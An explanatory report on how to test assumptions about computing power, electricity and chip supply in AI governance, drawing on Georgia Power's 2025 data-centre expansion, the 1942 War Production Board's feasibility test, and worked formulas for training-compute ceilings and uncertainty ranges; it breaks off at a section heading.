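# Testing capacity and feasibility assumptions in AI governance and compute planning

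## What capacity and feasibility mean for AI plans

Plans and rules for artificial intelligence (AI) rest on assumptions about how much computing power, electricity and training data the world can provide, and by when. A utility makes such an assumption when it builds power stations for data centres, the large computer sites where AI systems run. A government makes one when it restricts the export of AI chips, or when it attaches legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Testing the assumption means working out what the machines, power lines and factories can deliver before anyone spends money or passes laws based on it. Engineers, energy planners and wartime economists developed many of the methods long before anyone applied them to AI.

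Georgia's electricity regulator faced a decision of this kind in late 2025. The state's main utility, Georgia Power, wanted to add 9,885 megawatts (MW) of power supply by 2031, mostly for data centres, many of which had not signed a contract. All five commissioners voted in favour on 19 December, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025). Amy (2025), in *Georgia regulators approve 50% power capacity boost*, put the construction cost at $16.3 billion. The commission's staff estimated that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the coming decades, including interest and the company's profit.

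Five weeks before the vote, staff had advised the commissioners to approve only about 3,100 MW immediately, according to Canary Media's *Georgia’s lame-duck utility commission OKs massive, pricey gas buildout*. Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025), in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, pointed out that contracts under the commission's new customer-protection rules supported only about 1,900 MW of the request. Contracts from 2023 and 2024 supported some more, but those allowed a data centre to leave without penalty, and the rest of the request had no signed contracts behind it. Staff also doubted the company's forecasts, because the one from February 2025 put that year's load (the electrical power that customers draw) from large new projects 84 per cent above what the projects had reached by the end of July. Staff dropped their opposition after Georgia Power agreed to carry the financial risk of the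 new projects from 2029 to 2031. Opponents doubted that the company's promises would hold over the 40 or more years it takes to pay off a gas plant.

By July 2026 the approved capacity looked too small. Swartz (2026) reported in *Southern Company's data center pipeline keeps filling up* that a contract with OpenAI for a 3,200 MW site near Savannah had taken Georgia Power about 1,000 MW past what the commission had approved. But contracts don't guarantee load, and Utility Dive reported that summer that Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, had little more than 1,200 MW of data centre load running. In November the group was seeking bids for more generation, and critics still feared that other customers would pay if projects fell through, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* (2026). Nobody will know which side misjudged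 the load until the early 2030s.

Part of the problem is that very different quantities are all measured in megawatts. Georgia Power's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026) lists 76,200 MW of possible projects, 12,400 MW of customer commitments, and 8,500 MW of projects that had broken ground by the end of March 2026. On 23 April, Georgia Power (2026) put commitments at about 15,600 MW, and the number of committed customers had risen from 31 to 32.

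### Terms for what a system can deliver

Nameplate capacity is the rated maximum of a machine or plant, before downtime, losses and partial use. An imaginary data centre holds 50,000 H100s, AI processors made by Nvidia. Each H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The data centre's nameplate capacity is therefore about 99 quintillion operations a second.

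Now suppose that the local grid can supply only 70 MW. Epoch AI calculates the power a whole site needs by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5, which covers cooling and other equipment. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so each one needs about 1.75 kilowatts, and 70 MW will run 40,000 of them. The site's capacity, meaning the most it can deliver in a given period under stated conditions, is then about 79 quintillion operations a second. Electricity is the binding constraint, the input that runs out first and limits the whole plan, so buying another 10,000 chips would not increase the site's capacity.

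Chips also spend time waiting for data, for each other and for repairs. If the site averages 30 quintillion operations a second over a month, that is its throughput, the amount a system delivers per unit of time. Utilisation is the share of rated or requested capacity that users take up, here 30 per cent. The same throughput is 38 per cent of the capacity of the 40,000 chips that have power, so a utilisation figure means little without the capacity it is measured against.

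Lead time is the time between ordering or approving something and having it in service. If the utility needs four years to strengthen the connection, 10,000 of the chips sit idle for four years. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives real lead times of about four years for a large gas plant, more than ten for the average overhead transmission line and nearly two decades for the latest American nuclear expansion. A utility that wants a new gas plant running in the summer of 2031 has to commit to it by about the middle of 2027.

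Readers of capacity figures also need to separate stocks, which are amounts that exist at one moment, from flows, which are amounts per period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. This figure is a stock of chips sold, and chips take time to install. With a delay of one quarter, only about 16 million would have been running by then, and with two quarters, about 12 million. An example of a flow is the 2 million H100-equivalents of Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

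People most easily confuse new capacity with total capacity when they discuss growth rates. Epoch AI found that the amount of new AI computing capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. If a country owns 500 chips, buys 100 this year and buys 250 next year, its purchases grow 2.5-fold, but its stock grows by about 40 per cent, from 600 at the end of this year to 850 at the end of next year.

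A target is an amount someone intends to reach, while a forecast is an amount someone expects. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity at the end of 2025 and internally projects a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. This projection is closer to a target because it concerns what the company itself intends to rent. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 GW by the end of 2027 would require capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year. Outside analysts' estimate that OpenAI would have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026 is a forecast.

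A physical limit holds regardless of what anyone intends or expects, but it applies only to the thing it describes. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW, while training a leading model could take 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. No existing American plant could supply that alone, but a developer could spread the training over several sites joined by fibre-optic cable, so one plant's maximum output does not determine how large a training run can be.

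### From electricity to AI services

The supply chain of AI computing starts with electricity. Planners measure power, the rate of supply at a given moment, in megawatts or gigawatts (GW), and energy, the total over a period, in megawatt-hours or terawatt-hours (TWh, millions of megawatt-hours). The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW. At full capacity for all 8,760 hours of a year, they would use about 179 TWh. Epoch AI puts typical average consumption at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, which reduces the total to between 107 and 143 TWh.

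"The power of a data centre" can mean the power drawn by the whole facility, by its computing equipment or by the chips alone. The 20.4 GW covers whole facilities, and the computing equipment inside them accounts for 15.7 GW. For a site at full load, Epoch AI uses a ratio of about 1.4 between facility power and equipment power, with the difference going to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio between facility power and chip power is 2.5. At these ratios, a 1,000 MW facility has roughly 700 MW of computing equipment, of which the chips take 400 MW. Dividing the facility's 1,000 MW by the wattage of a bare chip therefore overstates the number of chips by a factor of 2.5.

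Chips are the other main input. Each has a processor and, beside it, stacked high-bandwidth memory, which is often the scarcest component. To add up different models, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's rated speed by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. In an example from Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), a million Google TPUv7 chips, each rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. American export rules use a related measure, total processing performance, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. For the H100 that is 1,979 times 8, or about 15,800, the figure used in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress.

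Both measures describe nameplate capacity and leave out memory and the links between chips. When Epoch AI accounted for these, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while rated computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

Megawatts do not convert to chips at a fixed rate. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more equipment power than OpenAI's at Abilene, Texas (1,037 MW against 824 MW), but Epoch AI estimates that it has less computing power (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000). The rate also changes with each generation of chips, as estimates for OpenAI show. The last column divides the first figure by the second.

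| End of year | OpenAI's data centre power | Estimated H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 2.0 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 1.5 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,700,000 | 1.1 kW |

OpenAI disclosed the power figures. Epoch AI derived the chip figures from them by assuming which chips the company used, so the fall in the last column partly follows from those assumptions. Even so, anyone who applies a 2023 conversion rate to a 2026 power plan will estimate little more than half of the true computing power, or less.

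Data centres use chips to train AI models and run services. Training is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and recent leading models take around 10^26 of them, according to Ostrovsky. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is rated at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second and would finish such a run in just under six days at full utilisation. At 30 per cent utilisation, it would take nearly three weeks. A free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model, so one megawatt-hour covers about 1.7 million answers. Agents use substantially more energy per task, so forecasts of electricity demand depend heavily on how people will use the models.

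### Who relies on these assumptions, and what errors cost

It has to be clear whether demand or supply was overestimated, because the two errors have opposite results. Overestimating demand leads a planner to build plants that stand idle, while overestimating what the plants can supply leads to a shortage of power.

Grid planners in the United States have faced both dangers. In the Pacific Northwest, electricity demand had grown 7 per cent a year for two decades, doubling every ten years. Forecasters assumed this growth would continue, and a public power agency in Washington State began building five nuclear plants. The energy shocks of the 1970s ended the trend. The agency finished one plant and announced in July 1983 that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, some customers are still paying for reactors that never ran. California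 made the opposite mistake. In August 2020, a heatwave pushed demand above planning targets, and grid operators ordered power cuts that reached nearly half a million people. Other failures contributed to those cuts, so they are weaker evidence about forecasting than the Washington default.

A poor forecast may also cost money before anyone has built anything. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices were 76 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Ostrovsky reports that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres, and that some observers blamed the grid operator's forecasts more than any real load. Developers often file connection requests with several utilities at once, so planners have to discount the requests, but by how much is disputed. Levy (2025), in *The AI bubble may be showing up in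 an unexpected place*, quotes the head of the mid-Atlantic market monitor saying "Nobody really knows" which projects are real. But the chief executive of PPL, a Pennsylvania utility whose customers had made financial commitments often worth tens of millions of dollars, saw no near-term risk of overbuilding generation.

Export-control officials need to know how much computing power a country could obtain without the chips they withhold. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 per cent in the United States. If officials overestimate Chinese production, they may give up a restriction that was working. If they underestimate it, they keep a restriction whose effect Chinese factories are already offsetting, and their own country's firms lose sales for little gain in security.

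Wrong assumptions about growth in computing affect AI regulators through compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply. If a regulator underestimates that growth, ordinary models soon exceed the threshold and create far more paperwork than intended. Overestimating it leads the regulator to set a threshold that few models reach.

Scenario forecasts such as AI 2027 base their dates on these quantities, and an error in the growth rate affects those dates far more than an error in the starting level. If the stock of chips triples every year, starting from double the true figure makes the predicted date of a milestone less than eight months too early. A forecast that assumes the stock triples every year when it only doubles will overestimate it fivefold after four years.

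### Feasible by what standard

A plan is technically feasible if known equipment and methods could carry it out, given enough money and time. Saying that a plan is feasible in this sense is a weak claim, and most disputes about AI infrastructure are about narrower claims.

Money is one such restriction. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their computing power each year would require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 8 per cent of today's world output. Spending that much is physically possible, but Epoch AI thinks it feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. An August 2026 case study of the developer Anthropic, in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

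A deadline can rule out a plan that is affordable and technically simple. A transmission line that takes ten years cannot serve a data centre due in two. Developers can sometimes avoid the delay by paying for on-site generation. The company xAI used on-site gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days. People living nearby bore some of the consequences. Nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, rose sharply near xAI's site in Memphis after the turbines were installed, and Ostrovsky notes reports that the turbines lacked pollution controls.

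Laws also restrict plans, and they can change faster than equipment can. New York has considered a one-year moratorium on large data centres, and at least nine states have considered repealing tax incentives for them, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A moratorium would lengthen a project's lead time without changing the technology. Repealing an incentive would keep a project legal but raise its cost, so its owner may prefer another state. Georgia exempts qualifying data centre equipment from its sales tax, so changing that exemption could make Georgia Power's load forecast wrong even if the country built just as many data centres.

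## How American planners tested the war production programme in 1942

The staff of Georgia's regulator doubted that customers would use all the power the utility wanted to add. American economists in 1942 had to judge supply instead. The armed services wanted far more weapons than the country had ever made, and the economists had to work out how many its factories could deliver.

The Planning Committee of the War Production Board, the civilian agency that President Roosevelt created in January 1942 to direct the war economy, tested the programme. Robert Nathan, a 33-year-old economist, chaired the committee, and another economist, Simon Kuznets, ran its research section. According to Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys*, Nathan had argued for all-out expansion since the early days of rearmament.

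Earlier planners had made the opposite mistake and underestimated wartime demand. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) recounts that in 1939 a board of businessmen told Roosevelt that the country did not need to expand its steel or aluminium industries. In 1942 the War Production Board's director of statistics reported a 14 per cent shortage of aluminium.

### From national income to a ceiling

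A country cannot spend more on war than it can produce, less what its civilians need, so planners first had to estimate total production with nearly everyone at work. Crum, Fennelly and Seltzer (1942) did this in *The National Product and Its Composition*. They put unemployment at about 4 million in January 1942, but expected the armed forces to absorb another 4 million people. They therefore expected the extra workers, about 3 million by 1943, to come mainly from women at home and young people in school or on farms. In recent years each additional million workers had raised annual output by about $5 billion. Three million would therefore add $15 billion to the 1941 total of $113.5 billion, bringing it to about $128 billion. After allowing for shortages of skills, plant and transport, they settled on $125 billion, or $130 billion if people worked longer hours and key industries expanded.

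The second step was to decide how much of the total could go to the war. At the committee's first meeting, on 20 February, Nathan presented an analysis that limited munitions and war construction to $40 billion in 1942, out of a national income of $105 billion to $110 billion. The limit for 1943 was $60 billion out of about $125 billion. Soldiers' pay and food would cost a further $7 billion in 1942 and $10 billion in 1943, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). On these figures, the war would take about 44 per cent of national income in 1942 and 56 per cent in 1943.

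In March the committee compared the ceiling with recent output. War spending, including pay, had run at $2.5 billion a month in January and February, or only $30 billion a year. Kuznets calculated that reaching the $40 billion ceiling, with pay and similar costs on top, would take an average of $4 billion a month in 1942 and about $6 billion a month by December. Holding the December rate throughout 1943 would yield $72 billion. Subtracting $11 billion to $12 billion for pay and other non-production costs leaves about $60 billion, which matches the figure from national income. The same small group made both calculations, so the match is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be. The committee's executive director also pointed out that the second method left out any growth during 1943.

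The committee then looked for the resource that would limit production. A study of man-hours suggested that the total number of workers would not be the limit, although there might be shortages of particular skills or in particular places. Fred Searls, a member of the committee, thought a full analysis of machine tools and factories was impossible because too much depended on designs, prices and manufacturers' ingenuity. The staff therefore turned to raw materials and began detailed studies of more than a dozen, including steel, copper and wool.

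### Comparing the ceiling with the demands

Each service and agency set its own objectives for the war programme, so the Board's economists had to add them together. The totals below come from the Civilian Production Administration's minutes and cover munitions and war construction.

| Date of estimate (1942) | Production year | Total demands | Judged feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 1942 | $47 billion | $40 billion |
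| 17 March | 1942 | $62.6 billion | $40 billion |
| 19 September | 1942 | about $55 billion | $45–47 billion |
| 17 March | 1943 | $110 billion | $60 billion |
| 19 September | 1943 | $97 billion, including unmet 1942 orders | $75–80 billion |
| 19 October | 1943 | $97 billion, including unmet 1942 orders | about $75 billion |

The planners' estimate of what was feasible for 1943 rose by a quarter between March and October 1942. The March estimate was in 1941 prices, so inflation may account for some of the increase, but by October the planners had also seen six more months of rapidly rising output.

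Other accounts give different totals. *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's history of the wartime government, puts the combined programme for 1943 at $115 billion at the time Nathan told the Board, on 6 October, that it was impossible. Both totals exceed the $75 billion ceiling, the committee's by $22 billion and the Bureau's by $40 billion.

The estimated maximum for 1942 proved slightly too low. According to *Full Tide of War*, the services' programmes came to about $60 billion, and the country produced 10 per cent more than the estimated maximum of $40 billion. Output was therefore about $44 billion, and the services' figure was some 36 per cent above it. This is a fairly clean test of the estimate because demands still stood at $55 billion in September, so a lack of orders cannot explain why output stayed near the estimated maximum.

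The forecast for 1943 is harder to check. In a series that Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce, the Board put munitions, war construction and new war plant at $79.8 billion for the year, near the top of Kuznets's September range. But the same series gives $66.1 billion for 1942, about 50% more than the $44 billion in the Bureau's account, so the two sources evidently use different definitions or prices. By 1943 the government had also begun cutting the programme towards the ceiling, which would have brought output closer to the estimate even if the estimate was wrong.

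The committee was too optimistic about aircraft. Roosevelt had called for 60,000 in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943. In March 1942 the committee judged that industry could build about 51,000 in the first year and at least 105,000 in the second. *Full Tide of War* gives the lowest schedules for those years as 47,000 and 86,000. Part of the gap arose because newer models were heavier. The Board's statisticians questioned whether counting aircraft made sense when a bomber used so much more material than a trainer.

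### Whether impossible goals help or harm

Nathan's committee wanted maximum production and argued that lower targets would deliver more usable weapons. If a programme's targets are 50 per cent above what the economy can make, factories finish whatever is easiest rather than two-thirds of every item. Kuznets found in September that output was well above schedule for some easy items and well below it for many harder ones, including parts that the easy items needed.

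*Full Tide of War* lists six reasons why the Board, at its meeting of 6 October, held that impossible goals were dangerous. Such goals threw production out of balance and justified building too many factories. They caused failures in other, often more important, programmes. They also made plans inflexible and materials harder to direct, and prevented coordination with the programmes of other countries.

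The damage spread through orders. A procurement officer with a deadline for tanks signed a contract with any producer he could find. The producer ordered steel, bearings and machine tools, and his suppliers ordered more machinery to keep up. They all then competed for the same materials, including materials for factories that would open too late to help. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels. During the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines closed briefly because materials had stopped arriving. The history that provides these examples is openly critical of supply officers and does not estimate how much output the country lost.

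High goals also encouraged people to exaggerate. Searls warned that optimistic announcements about production led the services to raise their requirements. Landon-Lane and Rockoff explain that the system for ranking orders also encouraged exaggeration. Officials could avoid blame for delays by giving every contract the top rating, A-1, and contractors passed the rating on to their own suppliers. Once nearly everything was A-1, the government had to create higher ratings.

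Some equipment would have been of little use even if factories had finished it on time. Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organisation, assumed that each soldier sent overseas would need at least 10 tons of cargo space, compared with 7.9 tons in the First World War. There were too few ships to carry a larger ground army and its tanks overseas, so the committee recommended a smaller one.

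The military also had a case. Thomas Blaisdell, another member of the committee, said the services were convinced that the rest of the economy would take care of itself if they had a free hand to buy what they needed. Blaisdell was an opponent, but the Civilian Production Administration's minutes show that his committee accepted part of the argument. It agreed that a large programme was a powerful stimulus to effort and put pressure on the government to cut civilian production. In March it had advised keeping the 1942 target of 60,000 aircraft for psychological reasons, although it believed the target was unattainable. Somervell conceded that the 1942 programme would probably run about three months late, but he objected that revising the goals would mean recalculating the Army's whole supply programme.

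The disagreement was about what happens when a plan falls short. The committee wrote in September that a target somewhat above the attainable level would do no harm, and might help, if officials had ranked every item by importance and could keep parts and finished weapons in balance. Shortfalls would then affect the least important items. The government had neither the ranking nor the controls in 1942, so shortfalls occurred wherever parts ran out. The same conditions apply to any ambitious target for building infrastructure.

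### How the dispute ended

On 8 October Kuznets showed the Planning Committee, which was drafting a resolution for the Board, what a $75 billion ceiling would mean. Aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies took up about $49 billion of the $97 billion programme for 1943. If those could not be cut, everything else would have to shrink from $48 billion to $26 billion. To reduce the opposition, he suggested that the government could leave the goals formally in place and schedule production as though they would be met three months late.

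On 13 October the Board resolved that the programme was beyond the country's capacity. Six days later its chairman, Donald Nelson, sent the Joint Chiefs of Staff the civilians' total of $75 billion and asked them which parts of the programme could wait until 1944 with the least damage to the war effort. According to HistoryNet, the military conceded that its goals should not be far above estimated maximum production, and Nelson agreed to a new system for allocating materials that would involve both soldiers and civilians.

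The demands had been falling unevenly since the spring. *Full Tide of War* puts the Army supply programme for 1942 at $62 billion on 1 February, $45 billion in April, $38 billion in May, $40 billion in September and $31 billion on 12 November. The last figure was about what the country had produced.

The opening and closing figures in this series may not be comparable. The opening figure is almost the same as the $62.6 billion that the committee's minutes give as the total for all the services, which included almost $15 billion of construction. The closing figure is close to the $31.6 billion that the Board later calculated for all munitions in 1942, without construction. If the series included construction at the start but not at the end, some of the apparent halving came from a change in what officials were counting.

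### The Controlled Materials Plan

The new system was the Controlled Materials Plan, which Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker working for the Board, announced on 2 November 1942. It rationed three metals: steel, copper and aluminium. Under the previous system, each factory applied to the Board for materials, and the Board could check an application only against the factory's past use. This favoured firms that were already ahead of schedule. The new plan sent materials down the chain of contracts instead, as Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe:

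1. Each of seven "claimant agencies", such as the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of each metal its programme needed.
2. The Board compared the requests with its forecast of supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency cut its programme to fit the allotment, then divided the metal among its main contractors.
4. Each contractor received an allotment number, which worked as a ration ticket, and passed part of the allotment to its subcontractors with its orders.
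5. The mill at the end of the chain accepted the number, delivered the metal and reported the shipment to the Board.

Makers of parts used in many products received their metal directly from the Board. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

In the last quarter of 1943, agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel. The Board expected the mills to produce 15.4 million and allotted just under 17 million, perhaps to keep the mills under pressure. The agencies passed about 15.9 million on to their main contractors. Planners meant control of three metals to restrain the whole programme, because an agency that received less steel than it had requested had to order fewer tanks or ships, and so needed fewer engines and less rubber and labour.

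Components were sometimes scarcer than metal. A shipyard might have all the steel it needed but lack valves or motors, so in 1943 the Board added separate schedules for critical components.

### What the timing of the Plan shows

Many historians have credited the Plan with the success of American war production. They rely mainly on annual figures, in which munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943. But the Plan began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory only in July. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found from the Board's monthly index that munitions output had by then reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. In Kuznets's quarterly estimates, war output rose by only 2.3 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

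Statistical tests for changes in trend led them to the same conclusion. Growth in most categories of munitions accelerated in January 1942, the month after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or 1944. Only ammunition sped up in between, in February 1943, before the trial began. After allowing for falling unemployment, the two economists found no statistically significant effect from the Plan. Most of their estimates were slightly positive but imprecise, so a small benefit remains possible.

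Nathan had foreseen the problem in October 1942, when he told his committee that the Plan would have little influence on 1943 output because of the delay between allotting metal and finishing a weapon. By the summer of 1943 the metals were also no longer very scarce. Agencies passed on only 93 per cent of the carbon steel they received in the third quarter, which suggests that contractors were not desperate for it.

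Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that output was slow to rise because of time-to-build, the lead time that factories and weapons need however well officials organise the work. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of labour fell at first while new workers learned their trade, then began to rise steadily towards the end of 1942, well before the Plan. They also argue that profits did much to coordinate the mobilisation, which they tentatively compare to the California gold rush. Their evidence for that comparison is much weaker than their evidence on timing. It rests on a few examples, such as the aluminium company Alcoa, which tripled its production once the government took on most of the risk of new plants.

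Their objection applies to the Plan, which distributed three metals from the spring of 1943, and not to the feasibility test. The test was an estimate of total output that Nathan's committee first used in February 1942. If the delays came from the time it takes to build factories, that is a reason to run such a test early. The committee opposed many new factories in March 1942 because they would open too late to contribute.

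It is less clear whether the test raised production. Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, concludes from the Board's documents that Kuznets and Nathan had an immediate effect on war spending in 1942 and 1943. Lower demands may explain why metals were no longer scarce by the time the Plan took effect, though new mills and smelters could also have ended the shortage. Total munitions output did not accelerate after the October settlement, but the monthly index adds up the value of everything delivered, whether or not the pieces formed usable sets, so it would miss most of the benefit the committee had promised. *Industrial Mobilization*, a later history of the war economy, judges that American output could have been even higher at its peak in late 1943.

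## Stating an assumption and calculating its ceiling

Robert Nathan's committee could show the armed services that their 1943 programme was too big by comparing it with a ceiling of $75 billion for munitions and war construction. Many assumptions about AI can't be checked this way because they lack a unit, a date or a definition.

### Writing a claim that could turn out wrong

The claim that "there will be enough computing power for AI training to keep growing" can't be proved false. A testable version might read: "By 31 December 2030, at least one company will be able to complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP at sites in the United States, in nine months or less, if it spends $200 billion on hardware." It would also include a probability, such as 60 per cent.

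| Part of the claim | In the example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 2 × 10^29 | "Enough" gives nothing to compare with the outcome |
| Unit | FLOP | Chips, megawatts and dollars grow at different rates |
| Date | 31 December 2030 | Without one, a failed forecast is merely late |
| Boundary | One company, one training run, American sites | Adding experiments or foreign sites changes the total |
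| Conditions | Nine months, $200 billion | They separate a shortage from a decision not to build |
| Probability | 60 per cent | About six in ten such claims should come true |

Whether OpenAI's "training computation" fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 depends on whether the term covers only the final training run or also the experiments. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's. But the total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

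A claim about what a company will be able to do is also hard to test because the company may never try, so the forecaster should say in advance what would count as evidence that it could. For the example above, that evidence could be one company having enough chips and power for such a run, whatever it uses them for.

### Calculating training computation

The number of chips and the length of a training run give its size:

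training computation = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

A cluster of 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, has a nameplate capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, it delivers 4 × 10^19 operations per second. Over a 100-day run, or 8.64 million seconds, that totals about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

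The 40 per cent utilisation figure is realistic. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, which at full speed would have produced about 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so utilisation was about 38 per cent. The number format matters more, because an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. In 8-bit, the same 100,000 chips could deliver 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Two estimates that differ by a factor of two may therefore assume different formats.

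The formula can also be used to calculate how many chips a run of a given size needs. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP over six months, in 8-bit arithmetic and at 40 per cent utilisation, needs about 16 million H100-equivalents.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, applied the same kind of calculation to a single site. GPT-4 took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so 20 such runs a month would take 4 × 10^26 FLOP. This is a ceiling for a site that does nothing else. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time. Josh You thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" to use around half of them for three months, because the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments.

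### Adding the power

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a facility needs about 2.35 times as much power as its chips, slightly below the 2.5 it uses now. It multiplied 1.96, which accounts for the rest of the server and the network, by 1.2 for cooling and losses in power distribution. At that ratio, each 700-watt H100 needs about 1,650 watts, which Epoch AI rounded up to 1,700, so the 100,000 chips need a 170 MW connection.

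Running 100,000 chips at full power for 100 days would use 408,000 megawatt-hours. At Epoch AI's figure of 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for American data centres, the electricity would cost about $35 million. The chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $3 billion. A developer who can afford the chips can usually afford the electricity, so a late grid connection is a bigger concern than the price of power.

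Estimates for later years also have to allow for better equipment and longer runs. Llama's 16,000 chips needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama's, which would require 135 GW if power grew in proportion. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double the work per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would divide the power requirement by 24, to about 6 GW.

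### Finding the binding constraint

To compare electricity with chips or data, a planner needs to convert each into the largest training run it would allow. A run that needs all of them can be no larger than the lowest of these ceilings. If a developer can choose between two ways of getting a resource, the higher ceiling applies.

Epoch AI used both rules for electricity. Spreading a training run over several campuses requires both enough total power and fast enough links between them, so Epoch AI took the lower of the ceilings set by these two requirements. It then took the higher of that result and the ceiling for a single campus.

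Removing the binding constraint helps only until the next one takes effect. Doubling a site's power supply is worth much less if there are only enough chips for a run 10 per cent larger.

### Carrying ranges through the calculation

Planners rarely know any of these inputs exactly. Suppose a planner is 80 per cent sure of each of these ranges: a developer will have 67,000 to 150,000 chips, utilisation will be 27 to 60 per cent, and training will last 67 to 150 days. Each range runs from the central figure divided by 1.5 to that figure multiplied by 1.5.

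Multiplying the three low figures gives 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and multiplying the three high ones gives 1.2 × 10^27. If the inputs vary independently, this range is far too wide, because there is only one chance in a thousand that all three fall below their low figures. Random sampling, known as the Monte Carlo method, gives a better one:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each input that fits its low, central and high values.
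2. Draw one value at random for each input and multiply them.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the results. The 1,000th and the 9,000th mark the ends of the 80 per cent range.

With lognormal distributions, the range is about 1.7 × 10^26 to 7.0 × 10^26. About one draw in 500 would put utilisation above 100 per cent, which is impossible, so a real model has to cap it. Epoch AI capped all the percentages in its study.

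Correlation between the inputs can change the range a great deal. If all three inputs always rise and fall together, the range is as wide as the one from multiplying the extremes. If developers with fewer chips train for longer, the two effects partly offset each other and the range narrows.

Two entries in Epoch AI's published table of correlations seem to have the wrong sign. The table gives a correlation of plus 0.5 between the length of training runs and the growth of chip production, but the stated reason is that developers will train for longer if chips are scarce, which implies a negative correlation. The entry linking run length to growth in power capacity has the same problem. If two inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, a correlation of plus 0.5 makes their product uncertain by a factor of about 2.0, while minus 0.5 keeps it at 1.5. If the model used the signs in the table,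 its ranges for power and chips are wider than the stated reasoning supports.

### When a plan needs everything at once

A plan that needs four things, such as power, chips, data and money, can be more likely to fail than to succeed even if each has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time.

| How the four requirements are related | Chance that all four are met |
|---|---|
| No two shortfalls ever happen together | 20% |
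| Independent | 41% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | about 56% |
| All succeed or all fail | 80% |

If the four requirements are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. In the worst case, each requirement fails in a different fifth of possible futures, so all four hold in only the remaining fifth.

Positive correlation makes an estimate of computation less precise, but it makes a plan that must meet several requirements more likely to succeed. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in chip production and growth in data centre power, because a boom in AI investment would pay for both. Competition for the same materials has the opposite effect, as in 1942, when using steel for tanks made it harder to finish ships.

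### Epoch AI's study of growth to 2030

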